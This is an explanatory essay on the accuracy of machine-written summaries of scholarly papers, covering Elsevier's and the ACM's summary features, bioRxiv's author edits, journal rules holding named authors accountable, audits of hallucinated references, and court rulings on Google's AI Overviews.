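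The 27% is probably lower than a determined checker would achieve. Saunders and colleagues told labelers to read only as much of the passage as they needed, and the flaws were meant to deceive them. The experiment is therefore a fair stand-in for an editor who skims the paper, but a poor one for a *Science* writer who has read it closely. Most of the extra flaws that labelers found with help were omissions, which people checking alone tend to overlook. Even with help, the labelers missed more than half of the intended flaws. The researchers also found signs that a model can sometimes detect that a summary is flawed without being able to explain why.

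Newer models can do some of the checking. *To Err Is Human* (2025) used one to look for mistakes in published AI papers. Human researchers confirmed 263 (83%) of the 316 mistakes it reported in a sample of 60 papers. In a separate test, it found 60% of 90 mistakes that the researchers had planted, with a rate of 66.7% for formulas and 55.9% for text. Comparing these rates with the human ones, most of which are lower, means little because the mistakes were of a different kind. How a model is given the paper may matter as much as the choice of model. In the Witwatersrand study of cancer papers, GPT-5 found far more of the contradictions when it was given only the relevant sections.

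A second check adds less if it misses the same errors as the first. If a person and a model each miss half of the errors, and miss them independently, together they miss a quarter. If both miss the same half, the second check catches nothing new. A human editor and a publisher's automated fact-check probably share one weakness, because either might approve an exaggeration that is already in the paper's abstract.

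## Elsevier and the ACM add machine summaries to published papers

Two large publishers have added machine-written text to the web pages of published papers without first showing it to the authors, who are best placed to check it. Elsevier, the biggest academic publisher, tested questions and answers written by a language model, and one answer badly misstated how much data a paper contained. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society whose Digital Library holds about 800,000 articles, showed machine-written summaries where readers expected the authors' abstracts.

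Both publishers backed down, at least partly, after authors complained. Neither appears to have published an error rate, so these cases are poor evidence of how often such summaries are wrong. They are better evidence of how hard it is for authors to correct a summary nobody told them about. bioRxiv, a server where biologists post papers before peer review, has offered the most generous terms so far by letting authors edit or delete the summaries of their papers. This doesn't help when nobody can reach the author.

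### Three measurements instead of 51

Times Higher Education's *AI summary ‘trashed author’s work’ and took weeks to be corrected* (2025) describes what happened to Madison Williams-Hoffman, a chemistry doctoral student. In September 2024 she published her first peer-reviewed article as lead author, in Elsevier's *Journal of Environmental Radioactivity*. It was about radioactive particles left by Britain's 1950s atomic bomb tests at the Montebello Islands, off Western Australia. Her team wanted to know how far the particles could move and how many of them marine life might swallow.

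The team collected 11 seabed samples from three locations. They split ten of them into 50 smaller batches and measured the plutonium in each. They also analysed the 11th sample, from a bay well south of the test sites, as a control, for a total of 51 measurements.

In March 2025 Williams-Hoffman discovered that the online version of the paper had a section of machine-written questions and answers directly below the abstract. The section stated that the study was based on three measurements. The model had apparently confused her methods with those of earlier research she cited.

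Three measurements would have been far too few to support the paper's conclusions, and Williams-Hoffman said she would dismiss any paper in her field with so few. Other specialists would presumably do the same. This makes the error unusually hard to catch, because a reader who believes it has good reason to stop reading before the methods section, which would have corrected it. The paper was also only a few months old, the age at which it was most likely to be read and cited.

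She didn't know how long the false answer had been online. Getting it corrected took several weeks and many messages. Elsevier later deleted the whole section, again without telling her.

One of her colleagues, who studies the ecological effects of bushfires, found similar mistakes in an AI summary of one of his papers. He reported them, but the journal's editorial department never replied. He said the summary was wrong the whole time it was online.

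### Elsevier's defence

Times Higher Education asked Elsevier why nobody had checked the answers for accuracy, told the author about them or given her a ready way to correct them. A spokeswoman replied that Elsevier regularly tested generative AI "with human oversight" and had removed the questions and answers when a short trial ended. She said Elsevier had clearly labelled them as AI-generated, invited users to rate them and linked to the sources so that users could verify the answers themselves.

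As reported, the reply doesn't answer either question or explain what the human overseers did. Elsevier eventually corrected and withdrew the text, so someone there had the power to do both, but there is no sign that anyone compared it with the paper before readers saw it.

A quick check might still have missed the error. The total of 51 comes from adding 50 batches and one control, so the paper may not state it in one place. If the model took the number three from a description of earlier research, a program that looks for supporting passages could have found that description and approved the answer. Williams-Hoffman would have seen the problem at once, but any other checker, human or software, would have needed to notice that the passage was about a different study.

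The label, the ratings and the links all leave the checking to the reader. From a label, readers know to be careful but not which sentence is wrong, and a rating is useful only if the person giving it knows whether the summary is correct. The links would help someone who already suspected an error, but "three measurements" sounds like a routine detail, and few people would look it up.

Deleting the section solved the problem only for new readers. When a journal corrects a paper, it normally publishes a notice so that people who relied on the earlier version can find out what changed. There was no such notice for readers who had already dismissed Williams-Hoffman's paper because of the false answer. Elsevier could easily have added a dated line saying that the answer had given the wrong number of measurements.

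Authors can have the same complaint when people write the text. Daily Nous' *Publishers Using AI-Written Abstracts of Your Work* (2024), a post on a philosophy news site, originally attributed to AI some faulty abstracts that the publisher Wiley had attached to scholars' chapters. The site corrected the story because Wiley's content team had written them. Wiley said its team wrote abstracts only when it could not get them from the contributors, and that this had happened with a couple of its *Companion* volumes in 2021. One contributor, Dr. Field, reported that Wiley had posted the proper abstract after the complaint.

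So the case for telling authors doesn't depend on who or what wrote the text. The main difference is the number of papers. Wiley's staff wrote abstracts for a couple of projects, while a publisher with a language model can add a summary to every paper it has.

### The ACM puts its summaries first

The ACM did this on a much larger scale. On 1 January 2026 it made its whole Digital Library free to read and launched a Premium edition with extra features, partly to spread the cost of running the site. *Evolving the ACM Digital Library* (Davidson and Graves, 2026) gives the official account. Jack Davidson chairs the Digital Library Board, which includes volunteers from the field, and Wayne Graves directs the library.

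Authors had little warning of the summaries. ACM's July newsletter, *The Blue Diamond* (2025), listed AI-assisted search and AI transcription of videos among the planned Premium features but did not mention article summaries. It said the list was growing and promised a limited public trial with a comment period.

The new features appeared in mid-December 2025, in what Davidson and Graves call a soft launch. *If LLMs can write abstracts, what's our job?* (Nelson, 2026) reproduces a page from 16 December for a paper by Casey Fiesler of the University of Colorado Boulder. The page opened with a machine-written summary, and readers had to select a tab to see the authors' abstract. Fiesler's social media post about this attracted a lot of attention.

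The order matters because readers normally assume that the authors wrote the paragraph at the top of a paper's page. Authors choose the words of an abstract carefully, and reviewers read it before publication. The ACM was giving the most prominent place on the page to a summary that the authors had not written and reviewers had not read.

Authors also complained that the summaries were wrong. One, posting as wilbowma, checked several and reported that all contained subtle inaccuracies that could mislead even experts who knew the work. The same author urged others to check their own summaries and complain to the ACM. In May 2026 a forum user, DonaldPShimoda, wrote that many colleagues had checked the summaries of their own papers and found at least one false or seriously misleading statement in almost every one.

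These reports are worrying, but they can't be used to estimate an error rate. Neither post gives the number of summaries checked or lists the errors, and people who found nothing wrong had less reason to mention it. But the people who checked were authors, who know their own papers well, and several of them seem to have reached the same conclusion independently, so serious errors probably weren't rare.

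The ACM restored the abstracts to their usual place. Michael Nelson, who sits on the Digital Library Board, recalls that this happened shortly after authors complained. The summaries are still available behind a tab, with a clear label and the date the model produced them.

### Who decided

Nelson calls the original order "a terrible idea" and says nobody told the board about it in advance. He can't recall any member suggesting it, and he wonders whether it was an oversight by an ACM employee or an engineer at Atypon, which supplies the library's software.

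He claims only that the board didn't know the summaries would displace the abstracts. The summaries themselves had come up at board meetings, where he had proposed that authors should be able to edit them.

Davidson and Graves write that the board reviews major changes to the library, and that a working group of board members and staff examined mock-ups and trial versions of the two editions. If both accounts are right, the ACM's review process missed the design choice that angered authors most. Perhaps nobody showed the working group that page, or the default changed later. Neither account identifies who made the decision.

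Oddly, the official article also doesn't mention that the abstracts had ever been behind a tab, or that the ACM moved them back. It acknowledges that some people objected to the summaries because of their accuracy, their overlap with the authors' abstracts and the role of AI in scholarship. It says the ACM responded by adding disclaimers, introducing ways to give feedback and refining how it generates the summaries.

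A member of the ACM's Publications Board apologized. Board members have also passed on complaints about the wider changes to the library. In *Petition*, forum user underscoreF shared a call to restore free access to the library's features. Someone posting as JAldrichCMU replied that he sat on the Publications Board, generally agreed with the petition and had taken it to both boards.

The ACM has answered for the episode better than Elsevier did. It changed the page quickly, and its officials have written about the episode under their own names. But authors whose summaries were wrong in December still can't learn from the official account how those summaries came to be the first thing readers saw.

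### How the ACM checks the summaries

The ACM says that volunteers scored vendors' output in trials, that software checks the facts in the summaries, and that staff will regenerate a summary if an author asks. According to the notice that wilbowma quotes, the ACM also audits the summaries regularly for hallucinations and other errors. But the ACM has also said that humans neither write nor review the summaries, so its audits can't involve a person checking every one. Any check that authors make comes after publication.

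The number of papers helps explain this. In March 2026 the company SciSummary announced that the ACM had chosen it as the default provider of summaries. Heckel (2026), in *SciSummary Partners with ACM to Bring AI Summarization to 300,000+ Research Papers*, says the company is processing more than 300,000 papers. This marketing announcement promises accuracy but gives no measurements of it.

A ten-sentence summary would take eight minutes to check at the pace of the crowdworkers in Beck and colleagues' experiment. Checking all 300,000 summaries at that pace would take 40,000 hours, or about 22 years for one full-time employee. Careful checking would take far longer, but if the authors shared the work, each would have little to do.

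The vendor trials show only how well the chosen system did on the papers in the trial. A system with a high average score can still make a bad mistake in any particular summary, and volunteers who hadn't written the papers may have overlooked some errors. Automated fact-checking covers every summary, but it can miss errors for the same reasons the model made them.

Correcting a wrong sentence by hand would be quicker than regenerating the summary. The model rewrites the whole summary each time, so it may remove one error and introduce another, and the author has to check everything again. If attempts are independent and a quarter contain an error, an author will need 1.3 attempts on average to get a summary without errors. If nine in ten contain an error, the average is ten. The attempts probably aren't independent, because the model is likely to make errors on the same passage again.

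The ACM could find out how serious the problem is by choosing 300 summaries at random, asking each paper's author to mark any false or misleading statement, and publishing the result. If 10% of the summaries contained a mistake, the margin of error would be about three percentage points either way. Authors who are annoyed by the summaries might be more likely to reply, so the ACM would need to follow up with those who don't. At ten minutes per summary, the checks would take only 50 hours in total.

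Such a test would need to use current summaries. The December 2025 complaints came before SciSummary's announcement, and the ACM says it has changed how it generates the text, so the early mistakes may not be typical of what readers see now.

### What readers gain

Davidson and Graves say the ACM wanted to help readers find articles and decide whether they are relevant, so the summaries use less technical language than the abstracts. They report that many users found the summaries useful, but don't say how many or how the ACM knows.

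bioRxiv made a similar case when it introduced its own summaries. In bioRxiv's *Broadening audience, increasing understanding* (2023), the server's staff point out that students, teachers, journalists and patients read papers that researchers wrote for other specialists. Even working scientists can struggle to follow a paper from another field. An abstract doesn't help these readers much if they can't understand it.

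Some evidence suggests that machine-written summaries can help. In the experiment that ASBMB describes, GPT-4 used more common words than the researchers had, such as "job" instead of "occupation". Its summaries also improved readers' opinions of the scientists. But Lyu and Ke's results showed that not every model writes plainly.

The ACM's summaries aren't necessarily short, either. According to the University of Latvia Library's user guide, *ACM Digital Library AI Summary and AI Podcasts*, summaries can be up to 100 words in search results and up to 400 on article pages. Nelson considers 200 words a good length for an abstract. A reader could therefore spend longer on the machine's summary than on the abstract it was meant to simplify, and a longer summary has more room for mistakes.

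Nelson thinks much of the authors' anger has little to do with errors. Authors don't mind when software extracts their citations or suggests keywords, and they rarely complain when it gets one wrong. They object to a summary that competes with the abstract because writing abstracts is part of their job. He compares the reaction to the uncanny valley, the idea that an almost human face is more disturbing than a cartoon. He thinks authors who know that a machine wrote a summary will find fault with its phrasing even if it has no substantive errors.

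This is probably true of some complaints, and it's a reason to treat authors' overall opinions of the summaries with caution. But it doesn't explain factual errors that authors report, such as a wrong number of samples, which anyone can check against the paper.

Nelson also cites what the novelist Michael Crichton called the Gell-Mann amnesia effect. People notice a newspaper's mistakes on subjects they know, then trust its coverage of everything else. Nelson suspects that researchers do the same with summaries, hating those of their own papers and welcoming those of other people's. He concludes that the ACM should stop producing a summary that resembles the abstract and offer several versions for different audiences, such as high-school students.

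The recommendation is sensible, because a plain-language version gives readers something the abstract doesn't. But the effect he describes is a mistake by the reader. If specialists find errors in the summaries of their own papers, outsiders should expect similar errors in the summaries they like. A high-school student is far less likely than a researcher to notice them. DonaldPShimoda objects that anyone who needs the summary doesn't know enough to see where it is wrong. Nelson accepts that a summary for high-school students will contain simplifications and perhaps errors.

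Whether that is acceptable depends on what the reader does next. Someone who goes on to open the paper can recover from a mistake in a rough summary, but someone who relies on the summary to rule the paper out can't. Helping readers decide whether to open a paper is one of the purposes the ACM gives for its summaries. Williams-Hoffman's case shows how a single wrong number could make a sound study look worthless.

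### Notice, correction and refusal

Authors in these cases had no clear right to know about the summaries, correct them or refuse them. Their options depended on the publisher.

| | Elsevier's trial | ACM | bioRxiv |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the text | Below the abstract | Ahead of the abstract at first, now behind a tab | Behind a tab |
| What authors could do about an error | Write to the publisher | Send feedback or ask staff for a new version | Edit the summary |
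| Could authors remove it themselves? | No | No sign of this | Yes |
| Information for readers | AI label, source links | AI label, date | A note if the author edited it |

bioRxiv did not start with these terms. In November 2023 it began posting every new paper with three summaries, which its partner ScienceCast generated from the full text. One was for people with little scientific training, one for scientists in other fields and one for experts. In January 2024 bioRxiv gave authors the power to edit or delete the summaries. It also dropped the middle version, which was too similar to the others.

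Nelson tried the feature in May 2026 on a paper about proteomics, the study of proteins. The paper's abstract had 219 words, the expert summary 107 and the general summary 88. He found both summaries easier to follow than the abstract, but he hadn't studied biology since high school and could only guess whether they were good. Another paper he opened had no summaries, so bioRxiv may no longer produce them for every paper.

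Editing is a better remedy than regeneration because the author can fix one sentence and leave the rest alone. But authors have an interest in making their work sound important, and scientists have approved many exaggerated press releases about their own research. Some authors will correct a wrong number but leave a flattering overstatement in place, or add one. Readers of bioRxiv's note at least learn that someone with a stake in the work has changed the text.

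The absence of a note is harder to interpret, because the author may have approved the summary without edits or may never have seen it. A second label for summaries that an author had checked and left unchanged would distinguish the two cases.

The ACM now dates each summary, which is a smaller improvement. Authors can tell whether a summary is older than their complaint, and readers can see that the text may come from an outdated model, but the date doesn't show what earlier versions said. Wikipedia keeps every past version of an article, and Nelson has proposed the same style of editing for the ACM, possibly limited to logged-in authors. A public history of changes would also have solved the problem with Elsevier's silent deletion.

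Publishers could instead ask for permission. Under an opt-in rule, a paper gets a summary only if the author agrees, while under an opt-out rule it gets one unless the author objects. The choice matters because most authors will usually not reply. In a hypothetical case, a publisher asks about 1,000 papers and gets 100 replies, with 80 agreeing and 20 refusing. It would release 80 summaries under opt-in and 980 under opt-out, including 900 for which no author had replied.

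Opt-in gives authors more control but would leave most papers without a summary, which defeats the aim of helping outsiders read them. Opt-out is reasonable if the publisher notifies authors, shows the abstract first and makes refusal easy. It is worth very little to authors who aren't notified, such as Williams-Hoffman, who didn't know there was anything to opt out of.

The summaries may also face legal objections. Williams-Hoffman's colleague called the practice a grey area of intellectual property. Critics of the ACM have argued that some of the papers it summarized carry licences that forbid derivative works. Whether a summary counts as a derivative work depends on how much of the paper's wording and structure it reproduces, so the answer could differ between summaries.

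The ACM seems to hold authors to a stricter standard than it holds itself. According to *Policies on Generative AI, LLMs, and Related Tools*, from the computing education conference SIGCSE TS, every named author of an ACM submission is accountable for any problematic content in it, whatever the source. No named person takes on that responsibility for a summary that the ACM adds afterwards.

### Summaries on request

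A publisher can avoid some of these problems by producing a summary only when a reader asks for one. ScienceCast's current tool works roughly this way, inviting users to paste in a link to a paper and receive a 60-second audio summary or a set of slides. A reader who has just requested a summary is unlikely to mistake it for the authors' abstract.

The drawback is that the author may never see the summary a reader gets. Each reader could receive a different text with different mistakes, and there would be no shared copy to correct. A wrong summary on the paper's page misleads more people, but one correction fixes it for all later readers. bioRxiv stores the summary but shows it only to readers who open a tab, which limits how many people an error misleads and still allows a shared correction.

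Audio summaries are even harder to correct. infoDOCKET (2025) reported in April that arXiv, a server for papers in physics, mathematics and computing, was testing automatic 60-second audio summaries with ScienceCast. The test covered high-energy astrophysics papers posted since December 2024, and arXiv expected to extend it to more subjects. An author can fix a written sentence in seconds, but has to listen to all of a recording and then have it remade. Publishing the script alongside the recording would help.

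### Authors whom nobody can reach

All of these remedies depend on an author being available to use them. bioRxiv can count on this more than most, because somebody has just uploaded the paper. The ACM's articles go back to 1951, and many of the early authors have died, while others have retired or left research. Nelson points out that neither opt-in nor opt-out really deals with this, and his own proposal to let authors edit has the same problem.

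The problem is currently smaller than the size of the archive suggests. According to the University of Latvia Library, the ACM's summaries cover almost all of its journals and proceedings from the past five years. Most authors from that period should still be reachable, although students who have graduated may no longer read their university email. Most papers also have several authors, and any one of them could check the summary.

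For older papers, a publisher could let other specialists propose corrections and have an editor approve them, as long as it states on the page that no author has seen the summary. Few people will volunteer to check the summary of an obscure paper from 1965, so most of those summaries would stay unchecked. The publisher could also leave older papers without machine summaries, and readers would then have to rely on the original abstract, or on the paper itself if it has no abstract.

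## The rule that named authors answer for every sentence

Journals don't accept a language model as an author because nobody can hold it to account, so the people named as authors answer for every sentence in a paper, including any a model wrote. Publishers that disagree about whether authors must disclose their use of AI still agree on this.

The rule makes named authors responsible for errors, but it seems much less effective at getting anyone to look for them. It dates from early 2023, and since then references to papers that don't exist have become steadily more common in the scientific literature. An author could catch such a reference in about a minute. Checking whether a sentence correctly describes someone else's finding takes far longer, so authors probably do that even less often.

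### Why a model can't be an author

The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE, 2023), which advises journals on misconduct, points out that a model can't take responsibility for a paper and, because it isn't a legal entity, can't declare a conflict of interest or manage copyright. Authors are therefore "fully responsible" for their manuscript, even the parts an AI tool produced.

The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) reaches the same conclusion from its definition of an author. Its *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors* requires every author to have contributed substantially to the research, drafted the text or reviewed it critically, approved the final version, and agreed to be accountable for all aspects of the work. The last condition means making sure that someone investigates and resolves any question about the paper's accuracy. A model could arguably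 meet the first two conditions. But if a reader writes in to say that a number looks wrong, even a model that rarely makes mistakes can't go back to the data, explain the mistake and publish a correction.

ICMJE (2026) expanded its guidance on AI in January. The new section, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing*, makes humans responsible for "reviewing and ensuring the accuracy" of anything written with AI. This goes further than COPE's statement because it requires people to check the text as well as answer for it. ICMJE also rejects AI-generated material as a primary source, so an author can't cite a chatbot's summary of a study in place of the study.

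The JAMA Network updated its AI guidance in August 2026. It reaffirmed that authors must be responsible for the accuracy of all the content they submit, according to NISO's *JAMA Network Releases Updated AI Guidance for Authors* (2026).

### What the ACM changed in 2026

The ACM also used to require disclosure. Under a policy approved in April 2023, authors could use generative AI to create content if they fully disclosed it in the paper (ACM, 2023). Spelling checkers and translation software were exempt, and authors were supposed to disclose if unsure.

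Under the 2026 policy, which SIGCSE TS quotes, authors who use AI to analyse data, write code or make a chart that bears on the paper's conclusions must describe this in detail in the methods section. Authors no longer have to mention using AI to help write the paper, but all the named authors still answer for any problematic content.

Suppose an author asks a model to summarize ten earlier studies for the background section of a paper. The author had to disclose this in 2023 but no longer has to. If the model misdescribes a study, the author is responsible for the error. The line between research and writing is harder to draw if the paper is a survey of those ten studies, because its conclusions rest on the summaries. This use probably counts as research, and the author should disclose it.

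If the ACM finds a problem before publication, it can reject the paper and impose further penalties. After publication, it can retract the paper. According to Mandryk (2023), in *ACM Publications Policy*, the ACM at that time banned authors from publishing with it for a year and wrote to each author's dean, department chair or supervisor if a reasonable person would have known that the conduct was inappropriate. She warned that invented references could count as falsification if authors used them to support a point. According to ACM's *Penalties for Publication Violations* (2023), a board or an ethics committee decides these cases and communicates its decisions confidentially, so outsiders can't easily find out how often authors are punished.

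"Problematic content" clearly includes an invented reference, which SIGCSE TS treats as grounds for rejecting a paper without full review. It's less clear whether the term includes a sentence that changes "reduced symptoms in mice" to "reduces symptoms".

### Should authors have to disclose?

A general co-chair of the ACM's RecSys 2027 conference argues in a blog post, *ACM's New AI Policy Is Almost Right*, for dropping disclosure because it tells readers very little. If a paper states that its authors used ChatGPT to improve the writing, readers still can't tell whether it fixed some typos or invented a citation. Many authors may not know whether they used AI, since it is now part of search engines, grammar checkers and reference managers. Stigmatizing AI writing also encourages people to hide it. The co-chair would drop special disclosure for research too, and have authors keep detailed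 logs of how they produced a result.

The co-chair works on automating research and admits to not being neutral. In the post, the co-chair concedes that reviewers will face more bad papers, including polished ones that take longer to recognize as bad. The co-chair says that an AI wrote most of the post, that it took about an hour, and that the co-chair takes full responsibility for it. Readers know who is responsible for a mistake, but they can't tell how carefully anyone checked the text.

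Compulsory disclosure doesn't seem to work well. Awesome Capital's *How Often Researchers Disclose Use of AI in Their Papers* (2026) summarizes two research letters on submissions to JAMA Network and BMJ journals, in which 3.3% to 5.7% of authors disclosed using AI. The share who used it is probably higher, so a paper without a disclosure statement could easily contain text from a model.

Honest disclosure of AI use could help an editor decide which papers to check closely, because papers with more signs of AI writing also contain more references that don't exist. But careless authors are probably the least likely to disclose, so the papers that most need checking would often come without a disclosure.

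The ACM's change also leaves authors with conflicting rules. The Royal Society's *Use of Artificial intelligence (AI) and AI-assisted technologies* still requires a statement in the published work. ICMJE's *Use of AI by Authors* warns that journals may treat nondisclosure as misconduct in some circumstances. COPE's newer guidelines list undisclosed AI involvement among the kinds of misrepresentation that justify retraction, according to Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more*. So an author who doesn't disclose using ChatGPT to draft a paragraph breaks no ACM rule but could face retraction elsewhere.

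The ACM is probably right about copy-editing. Its position is weaker on summaries of earlier research, because readers would want to know if a model had described a study the authors never opened. But few authors would admit to that, even if the policy required it.

### An audit of 111 million references

References offer a way to test whether authors check what they submit. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched the 111 million references in 2.5 million papers for titles that don't exist. The papers, posted or published since 2020, came from arXiv, bioRxiv, the Social Science Research Network (SSRN) and PubMed Central, an archive of peer-reviewed biomedical articles.

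1. The researchers extracted the title of each reference and searched for it in two large indexes of scholarly work, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex. They found 95.1% of the titles.
2. A small language model removed entries that were unlikely to be academic references and cleaned up titles that the software had extracted badly. A second search left 1.54% unmatched.
3. They looked for the remaining titles on Google Scholar.
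4. They compared the share still unmatched with the share from before language models were in wide use. Typing errors and obscure sources had always left some references unmatched, but that share was fairly stable until late 2022. They attribute the excess since then to hallucination.

The method estimates how many references are invented, but it does not prove that any particular reference is. The table gives the estimates for August 2025, the last month in the calculation.

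| Collection | Share of references that don't exist | Estimated number that month |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 0.27% | 8,140 |

The arXiv papers in the audit had about 30 references each, so a rate of 0.39% means roughly one invented reference for every eight or nine papers. Zhao and colleagues estimate that all four collections together gained 146,932 invented references in 2025, assuming the trend up to August continued for the rest of the year. The rise began in 2023, was steepest from mid-2024 and showed no sign of levelling off. The researchers suggest the later acceleration came from AI tools that search the web and generate citations automatically.

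Most of the increase came from papers in which no more than a tenth of the references were unmatched, not from a few terrible papers. The rates were highest in the social sciences and computer science, and higher for authors working alone or in small teams. Senior authors on the affected arXiv papers had published 62.1% fewer earlier papers than senior authors on similar papers without the problem. Among biomedical journals, the most influential tenth did better and the least influential tenth did worse, with no clear pattern in between.

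Larger teams had fewer invented references than small ones, so the main problem doesn't seem to be that authors leave the checking to each other, though a rule that makes every author responsible for everything might tempt them to. Larger teams may use models less for finding references, or include someone who knows the literature well enough to notice a strange title. Even an expert could be fooled, though, because the real researchers named in invented references tended to be prominent, with 68.8% more publications than those named in comparable real references.

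A second audit also found a steep rise but a far smaller total. In a letter to the *Lancet*, Maxim Topaz and his colleagues reported on nearly 2.5 million open-access papers in PubMed Central. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports that one paper in 2,828 contained an invented reference in 2023, one in 458 in 2025, and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. Topaz's team found just over 4,000 invented references in about three years of papers, while Zhao and colleagues estimate twice that number in PubMed Central for August 2025 alone.

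Much of the gap probably comes from how Topaz's group chose which references to check. It checked only the 77% that had a PubMed identifier, according to beSpacific's *Fabricated citations*, which reproduces part of the letter. A commenter on Retraction Watch's article points out that an invented paper usually won't have one. Practical Neurology adds that the group tested how many of the flagged references were fake but not how many fakes it had missed. Zhao and colleagues' estimate could be too high because it would include the effect of anything else that has made references harder to match since 2022. The rise is well established, but the total is still very uncertain.

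### Invented references at NeurIPS

Hallucinated references have passed peer review at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Goldman (2026), in *NeurIPS, one of the world’s top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers*, reports that the company GPTZero checked more than 4,000 papers accepted in 2025 and found over 100 hallucinated citations in at least 53 of them. At least three reviewers had read each paper, and the conference had told reviewers to flag hallucinations. Some of the citations named "John Smith" and "Jane Doe" as authors. Others altered the title of a real paper or added authors who don't exist.

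GPTZero sells this kind of check, and another conference, ICLR, has hired the company, so it benefits from alarming results. But its staff confirmed each flagged citation by hand, and anyone can look up a reference to check its findings.

The NeurIPS board replied that even if 1.1% of papers had incorrect references because of language models, this didn't necessarily invalidate the papers' content. An author might have given a model a partial description of a real paper and asked it to format the reference. That is a reasonable explanation for a wrong first name or a reworded title, but not for a reference that resembles no real paper.

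### Does the rule lead to checking?

The audits can't show what would have happened without the rule, because it was in force during the whole increase and there was no comparison group. Authors may be catching many invented references. Zhao and colleagues cite experiments from 2023 to 2025 in which models hallucinated between 19.9% and 91.4% of their citations. At a rate of 20%, if models supplied 2% of the references on arXiv and nobody checked them, 0.4% of all references would be invented, which is about what the audit found. If models supplied 10%, the invented share would be 2% without checking, so authors would have caught about four-fifths of the fakes. Nobody knows which of these shares is closer to the truth.

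Zhao and colleagues compared 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references with their published versions, and estimate that 85.3% of the invented references remained. The authors had another chance to check their references before publication, and the journals' editors and reviewers missed the problem too. At arXiv, an estimated 78.8% of invented references got past the moderators, whose job doesn't include checking references.

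Authors have also had little reason to fear punishment. Retraction Watch reports that by February 2026, publishers had taken no action on more than 98% of the affected papers in Topaz's audit. Some of those papers were only weeks old, but others dated from 2023.

Editors disagree about what the punishment should be. Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, both former editors of JAMA journals, argue that a journal should retract any paper with a hallucinated reference, because authors accept responsibility for the entire content. They think this might make other authors check more carefully. David Resnik, who studies research integrity at the US National Institutes of Health, says the punishment should depend on how much the study's results rely on the reference. Topaz agrees, and says a correction may be enough when one or two invented references are incidental to the findings. Many cases fit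 that description, since 91% of the affected papers had only one or two.

Topaz's position is fairer to readers who want to use the rest of the paper. But Bauchner and Rivara have a point about incentives, and a strict penalty is easier to defend when the mistake is so easy to avoid.

Some organizations became much stricter in 2026. ACL, a conference on computational linguistics, rejected more than 100 papers it had accepted, after software flagged their references and human experts confirmed that some did not exist. It made no difference whether a person or a model had written those references. The Next Web reports that arXiv will ban authors for a year if their papers show obvious signs of unchecked AI text, such as hallucinated references or leftover chatbot instructions. These measures came too late to affect the August 2025 figures. If they do work, it will probably be partly because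 software helps find violations, since penalties have little effect when nobody checks.

### Why a finding is harder to check than a reference

A program can usually check whether a reference exists by searching for its title, without needing to understand the paper. Zhao and colleagues chose references for this reason, and describe made-up ones as one of the easiest kinds of hallucination to detect.

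Now take a sentence that says a 2021 trial "showed that the drug prevents strokes". To check it, someone has to get hold of the trial, which may be behind a paywall, and find the result. They then have to compare the patients, the dose and the length of the study with what the sentence implies, and decide whether "prevents" is too strong. Two experts might disagree about that. If it takes one minute to look up a reference and 15 minutes to check a claim against its source, a paper with 50 references needs 50 minutes for the first job and more than 12 hours for the second. (These times are only illustrative.)

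Invented references are a sign of a problem that is probably larger. Zhao and colleagues say that citing real papers for claims they don't make is more common and harder to detect. Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, told Retraction Watch that invented references are the "tip of the iceberg". Neither the audit nor Hosseini's comment measures the larger problem. Nobody can have read a paper that doesn't exist, so at least some authors are submitting claims without having read a source for them. Others might know the field well, describe every study correctly and leave only the formatting of the references to a model.

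Enforcement has concentrated on errors that software can find, which could lead authors to do nothing more than run a reference checker. A paper with only real references could still exaggerate half the findings it cites, and it would pass the kind of screening that ACL used.

The danger is greatest in review articles, which consist largely of summaries of other studies. Topaz's group found that reviews had a 57% higher rate of invented references than other papers. Doctors and health officials rely especially on systematic reviews, in which researchers search for every relevant study by a set method and combine the results. Ella Flemyng, head of editorial policy and research integrity at Cochrane, which produces such reviews, called Topaz's findings serious but wanted more detail about the AI system behind them. She told Retraction Watch that adding "biased, unsystematic AI slop" to the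 literature would be a serious step backwards.

In a systematic review, the reported results of earlier studies are the data, so a misreported finding can change the conclusion. ICMJE tells authors to describe any use of AI for data collection or analysis in the methods section, which seems to include using a model to extract results from the studies under review. Review authors have the same responsibility as other authors, but they have many more sentences to check against other people's papers.

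### Where the rule stops

The rule covers whatever the authors submit. If they use a model to summarize earlier work in the introduction, or to write a lay summary for patients submitted with the manuscript, they answer for the result. The rule doesn't cover a summary that a publisher or search engine later makes of their paper. The false claim about Williams-Hoffman's measurements was in Elsevier's text, so the rule didn't make anyone answer for it.

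ICMJE's 2026 principles come closest to filling this gap because they apply to editors and publishers as well as authors, whereas COPE's statement concerns only authors. Under the ICMJE principles, publishers should disclose which AI tools they use and for what purpose "at any stage of the editorial process", but a summary added to a finished paper arguably falls outside that process. The principles also make "humans" responsible for the accuracy of AI-generated content, but don't specify which humans are responsible for a publisher's summary. Neither ICMJE nor COPE has authority over search engines.

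ICMJE expects each paper's corresponding author to be available after publication to respond to criticism. A reader who finds an error in the paper can write to that author, who can ask the journal for a correction. If the error is in a search engine's summary of the paper, the author can confirm the error but can't correct it.

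## Google's AI Overviews and liability in court

Google's AI Overviews are answers that a language model writes and Google shows above its ordinary search results. They appear without an editor's review or a named author. In May 2026 a regional court in Munich ruled that an Overview was Google's own statement and ordered the company to stop making false claims about two publishers. The decision is preliminary, and Google has said it will appeal.

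Even if other courts agree, readers of science will probably gain little. The publishers won because the Overview had damaged their reputation. An Overview that distorts a scientific finding can do a lot of harm without damaging anyone's reputation, and then perhaps no one has a right to sue.

### How Google assembles an Overview

Google's search engine looks for web pages relevant to the query, and a language model summarizes them. LG Berlin II (2026), a trademark ruling by one of Berlin's regional courts, explains that the model follows Google's instructions for this. The Munich ruling, LG München I (2026), adds that parts of the summary carry a link symbol. Clicking it opens a box of pages that may be references for that part or just further reading, so a link doesn't necessarily show where a claim came from.

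Suppose one page reports a trial of a drug, a second describes its side effects, and a third is about another drug with a similar name. The model can combine them into a sentence that appears on none of those pages. Each page has an owner who is responsible for it, but no person wrote the combined sentence.

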